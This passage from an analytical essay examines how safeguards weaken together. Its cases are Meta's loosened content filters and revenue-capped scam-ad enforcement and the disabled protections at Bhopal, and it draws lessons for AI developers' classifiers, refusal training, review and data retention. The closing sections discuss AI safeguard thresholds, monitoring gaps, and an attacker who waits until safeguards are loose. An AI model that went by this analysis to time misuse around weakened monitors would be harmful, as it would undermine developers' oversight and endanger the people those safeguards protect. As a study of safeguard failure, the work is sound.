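The clearest sign that misses increased is the prevalence of violent content, which rose by between 30% and 50% in the first quarter. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a further rise to its own efforts to reduce mistakes, and said it had taken steps against it. This admission is good evidence because Meta had presented the changes as a success. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), prevalence fell by about a fifth at the end of the year, after the company adjusted its automatic detection.

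The rise in the measured prevalence of violent content from 0.06–0.07% to the latest 0.20–0.21% can't all be attributed to looser filters. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had retrained the reviewers who label its samples, so part of the rise that summer came from the measurement. Meta also planned to use AI tools to measure prevalence in later reports. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes the latest increase to world events, which would put more violent footage on Facebook regardless of the filters.

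The evidence on bullying is weaker. The increase in early 2025 was one view in 10,000, and Meta attributed it to a single month. Facebook's figure was higher almost three years earlier, at 0.08–0.09% (Bickert, 2022, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022*). The measure also leaves out bullying that reviewers can recognise only from its context (Meta, *Community Standards Enforcement Report*), and automated filters are likely to have the most trouble with those cases.

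Most other categories stayed roughly level. Users' reports may have caught some of the posts that the filters no longer removed, or the filters may have been removing many posts that hardly anyone saw. A developer that wanted to relax its own filters could fairly point out that a large cut in wrongful removals did not produce a comparable rise in every kind of harm.

#### Fewer mistakes or less enforcement

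Meta says it improved some of its filters as well as raising thresholds and switching off the filters that made too many errors. Critics doubt that accuracy explains much of the change. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations.

Judging roughly from Meta's figures, much of the 75% fall in mistaken removals came from removing less. Near the end of 2024, between 10% and 20% of removals were mistaken. The following summer, the share on Facebook was just under 10%. If the share was 10% both before and after, correct removals also fell by 75%. If it dropped from 20% to 10%, correct removals fell by 44%.

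This calculation mixes American and worldwide figures, and Meta has not explained how it counts mistakes. But total removals fell. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) reports that removals of spam on Facebook halved in one quarter, from 730 million to 366 million, and that removals for hateful conduct fell to 3.4 million, the fewest since 2018. The hateful conduct figure partly reflects the new rules, because posts they now allow no longer count as violations or as misses.

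#### Why this is only close to a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes conditions for one group but not another, and they compare the two. Meta's announcement has some features of a natural experiment. It has a date, it affected many categories at once, and the company measured wrongful removals and remaining violations before and after.

However, there is no clean comparison group. Meta kept searching for the most severe violations and hiding bullying from teenagers, so either those violations or teenagers' accounts could have served as a comparison. Separate figures for teenagers and adults would show whether bullying rose more where Meta had loosened its filters, but its announcements give only combined figures.

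A bigger problem is that Meta changed its rules, fact-checking, demotions and ranking of posts on certain subjects at the same time as its filters. Iyer (2025), in *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, expected the ranking change to matter most. If users saw more violent posts because the ranking system promoted them, prevalence would rise even if the filters missed no more than before. Meta's explanation in the second quarter makes this less likely for violent content, but it does not show how much of the rise came from each change.

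### A limit on the revenue that enforcement could cost

Revenue is far more prominent in what we know about Meta's advertising. In November 2025, Reuters published an investigation based on internal Meta documents. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces it with the articles that followed.

According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems predicted with at least 95% certainty that the advertiser was committing fraud. In the first half of 2025, Meta also did not let the team that vetted suspicious advertisers take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of the company's revenue, or about $135 million. The manager in charge told colleagues, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

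Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He said the documents gave a selective view. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that the company had removed more than 134 million scam advertisements so far that year. Reuters does not report him disputing the 95% figure.

A certainty requirement implies a judgement about the cost of errors. Let p be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. If the two errors are the only costs, a company should ban the advertiser when

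p × harm from leaving a fraudster > (1 − p) × harm from banning an honest advertiser.

Meta's 95% threshold balances the expected harms if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster on the platform. By contrast, if attacks were as rare as 1 in 10,000, Google DeepMind's weights for its probes implied that one miss counted as much as about 1,000 false alarms. A ban does far more damage to an honest business than a blocked prompt does to a programmer, so the two companies' thresholds should differ, though perhaps not by this much.

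Meta charged suspects below the 95% threshold more to place advertisements, to make fraud less profitable. Stone said tests of these "penalty bids" showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue.

#### How one number constrains every measure

The manager noted that the limit covered lost revenue from scams as well as from harmless advertisements blocked by mistake. If every enforcement measure counts, the rule is

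Σ(scam revenue lost + honest revenue lost) ≤ 0.0015 × total revenue,

with the sum running over all the measures. A stricter ban threshold, an extra review or a new identity check all use part of the same $135 million. If one measure costs $100 million, the others have $35 million between them.

A perfect detector could stop every scam under a false-positive limit, but only $135 million worth under the revenue limit. If a fifth of the blocked revenue came from honest advertisers, a perfect detector would raise the scam revenue that Meta could block from $108 million to $135 million, or by a quarter. According to one document, the legally riskiest scam advertisements brought in $3.5 billion every six months, so even a perfect detector could have blocked less than 4% of that revenue.

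The limit could also rule out a whole kind of protection, such as verifying every advertiser's identity. Meta's staff estimated that this might cost up to 4.8% of revenue, 32 times the limit, plus about $2 billion to set up. In markets where Meta did verify advertisers, its tests found that scam advertisements immediately fell by as much as 29%.

But a fixed limit makes protections compete rather than weaken together, so if one becomes stricter, another may have to become looser. They would all come under pressure at once if managers reduced the limit, for example from 0.15% to 0.10% after a poor quarter. If Stone is right that the figure was a projection, a team could have exceeded it with a good enough argument, but would still have had to make that argument for every costly measure.

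#### Staff, computing and the Chinese crackdown

The documents also describe Meta weakening several protections to save money. In early 2023, it laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands. It was also spending so heavily on virtual reality and AI that it told safety staff to restrict their use of computing power. That year, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about fraudsters' messages. The documents do not show that the cuts caused this failure rate, and Stone said the company has since substantially increased the number of staff who work on scam advertising.

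Meta's handling of Chinese advertising comes closest to a measured case of safeguards loosening together. In the second half of 2024, a special team reduced banned advertisements from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese revenue. According to a document from late that year, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies to "unlock" revenue, and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned advertisements made up about 16% of Meta's Chinese revenue.

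Stone disputed this account, saying that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere. Meta also restored the freeze on new agencies in late 2024 because so many of them had broken the rules. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had asked for.

Human review of advertisements from Meta's large Chinese partners was another weakness. When a filter flagged one of these advertisements, it stayed online until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. A shortage of reviewers therefore turned correct flags into misses, as unread referrals did in Yang's calculations about AI agents.

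A large enough penalty did lead Meta to tighten its checks on advertisers. Taiwan threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam advertisement, and staff calculated that the total would exceed Meta's profits there. The company rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadline. Elsewhere, it expected fines for scam advertisements to reach at most $1 billion, much less than it earned from those advertisements.

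### Bhopal

In the early hours of 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous chemical used to make pesticide, escaped from a storage tank in Bhopal and drifted over nearby homes. The leak killed more than 3,800 people, according to *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath*. Water had entered the tank, which held about 41 tonnes of the chemical, and started a reaction that produced heat and pressure.

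The plant had three main physical protections. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, a refrigeration system kept the liquid cold to slow any reaction, a scrubber neutralised escaping vapour with caustic chemicals, and a flare burned what remained. The staff were a fourth protection, since they had to notice a problem and respond.

| Protection | Condition on the night | Reason |
|---|---|---|
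| Refrigeration | Out of use since June; liquid at 15–20°C instead of about 0°C | Linked to cost cutting; the equipment had reportedly gone to another part of the plant |
| Scrubber | On standby since 23 October | Production of the chemical had stopped |
| Flare | Out of service | Repairs to a corroded pipe |
| Staff | Fewer, and with less training | Cost cutting |

The dates and temperatures come from Union Carbide's own report, as quoted in *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, a page by the campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) also reports that all three physical protections were unavailable, and adds the details about the pipe and where the refrigeration equipment was moved.

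*The export of hazardous industries in 2015* links the cuts in staff, training and the upkeep of safeguards, including refrigeration, to the Bhopal plant's financial losses. This is a clear example of correlated weakening. The campaign group Bhopal Medical Appeal goes further in *The Crime of Union Carbide 02*, claiming that the plant lacked suitable instruments and people to warn of rising pressure.

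The scrubber and the flare were out of use for a different reason, a halt in production. According to a statement from the Indian subsidiary in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 07*, the plant stopped making methyl isocyanate on 22 October because it had stored enough. The scrubber went on standby the next day. An encyclopaedia article, *Bhopal disaster*, describes the repair of the flare as part of the same shutdown and reports that the plant began making pesticide again in late November with the flare still out of service. Saving money does not directly explain either outage, although a plant with a small maintenance budget may let its pipes corrode for longer.

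Repairing equipment during a shutdown is normally sensible, but the two main tanks still held 84 tonnes between them. Suppose the scrubber and the flare each had to be out of use for 41 days a year, the time between 23 October and the leak. Both would be unavailable on about five days a year if the outages came at unrelated times, but on all 41 if they took place during a single shutdown. Even if both had been working, they might not have coped with such a large release.

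#### Sabotage or an accident

Union Carbide has long maintained that the reaction started because a disgruntled employee deliberately put water into the tank. Others say the water leaked in by accident while workers were washing out nearby pipes. Which account is right matters a great deal for deciding who was to blame.

Who let the water in matters less for the condition of the protections. Refrigeration would have slowed the reaction in either case, and Union Carbide itself reported that a lower temperature would have left much more time to act. If the company is right that an employee sabotaged the plant, Bhopal is also a closer precedent for AI misuse, in which someone causes harm on purpose. An employee who knew that the scrubber and flare were out of use could have chosen that moment, just as the attacker in the model of false-positive limits waits until the safeguards are loose.

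### What carries over to AI safeguards

An AI developer's executives, like Meta's or Union Carbide's, control one budget that pays for several protections. The precedents also show that protections can loosen together for reasons that have little to do with money. At Bhopal, people apparently treated an idle production unit as safe even though its tanks were full. A developer could similarly exempt a product from classifiers and review because it seems low-risk, then leave both exemptions in place after a more capable model arrives.

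Software is much easier to restore than machinery. An operator at Bhopal noticed higher pressure in the tank at 11 p.m., and someone reported a release of gas at 12.15 a.m., according to *Union Carbide India Ltd, Bhopal, India. 3rd December 1984*, a summary by the British safety regulator, HSE. Nobody could have reinstalled the refrigeration and cooled 41 tonnes of liquid in those 75 minutes, but an engineer could return a classifier to its old threshold in a few minutes. Refusal training and review take longer to restore, because refusal training usually needs a new version of the model and review may need new staff.

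A quick repair also depends on noticing the damage. Meta could have reset its filters in a day, but it announced its changes in January, reported more violent content in May, and in August attributed a further rise to those changes. It could measure the effect because it can sample what people see on its platforms. An AI developer can likewise sample conversations, but only those it has kept, so an exemption from data retention removes some of the evidence that would reveal a failing filter.

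Meta's misses were also common enough to count. Violent content appeared in several of every 10,000 views, so an increase showed up within a quarter. The worst misuse of AI is likely to be much rarer. Suppose a developer's safeguards let through one catastrophic attack every ten years on average, and looser settings raise that to one every five. The chance of a year without an attack falls only from 90% to 82%, so the developer could run the looser settings for years before it saw a reason in the record of attacks to change them back.
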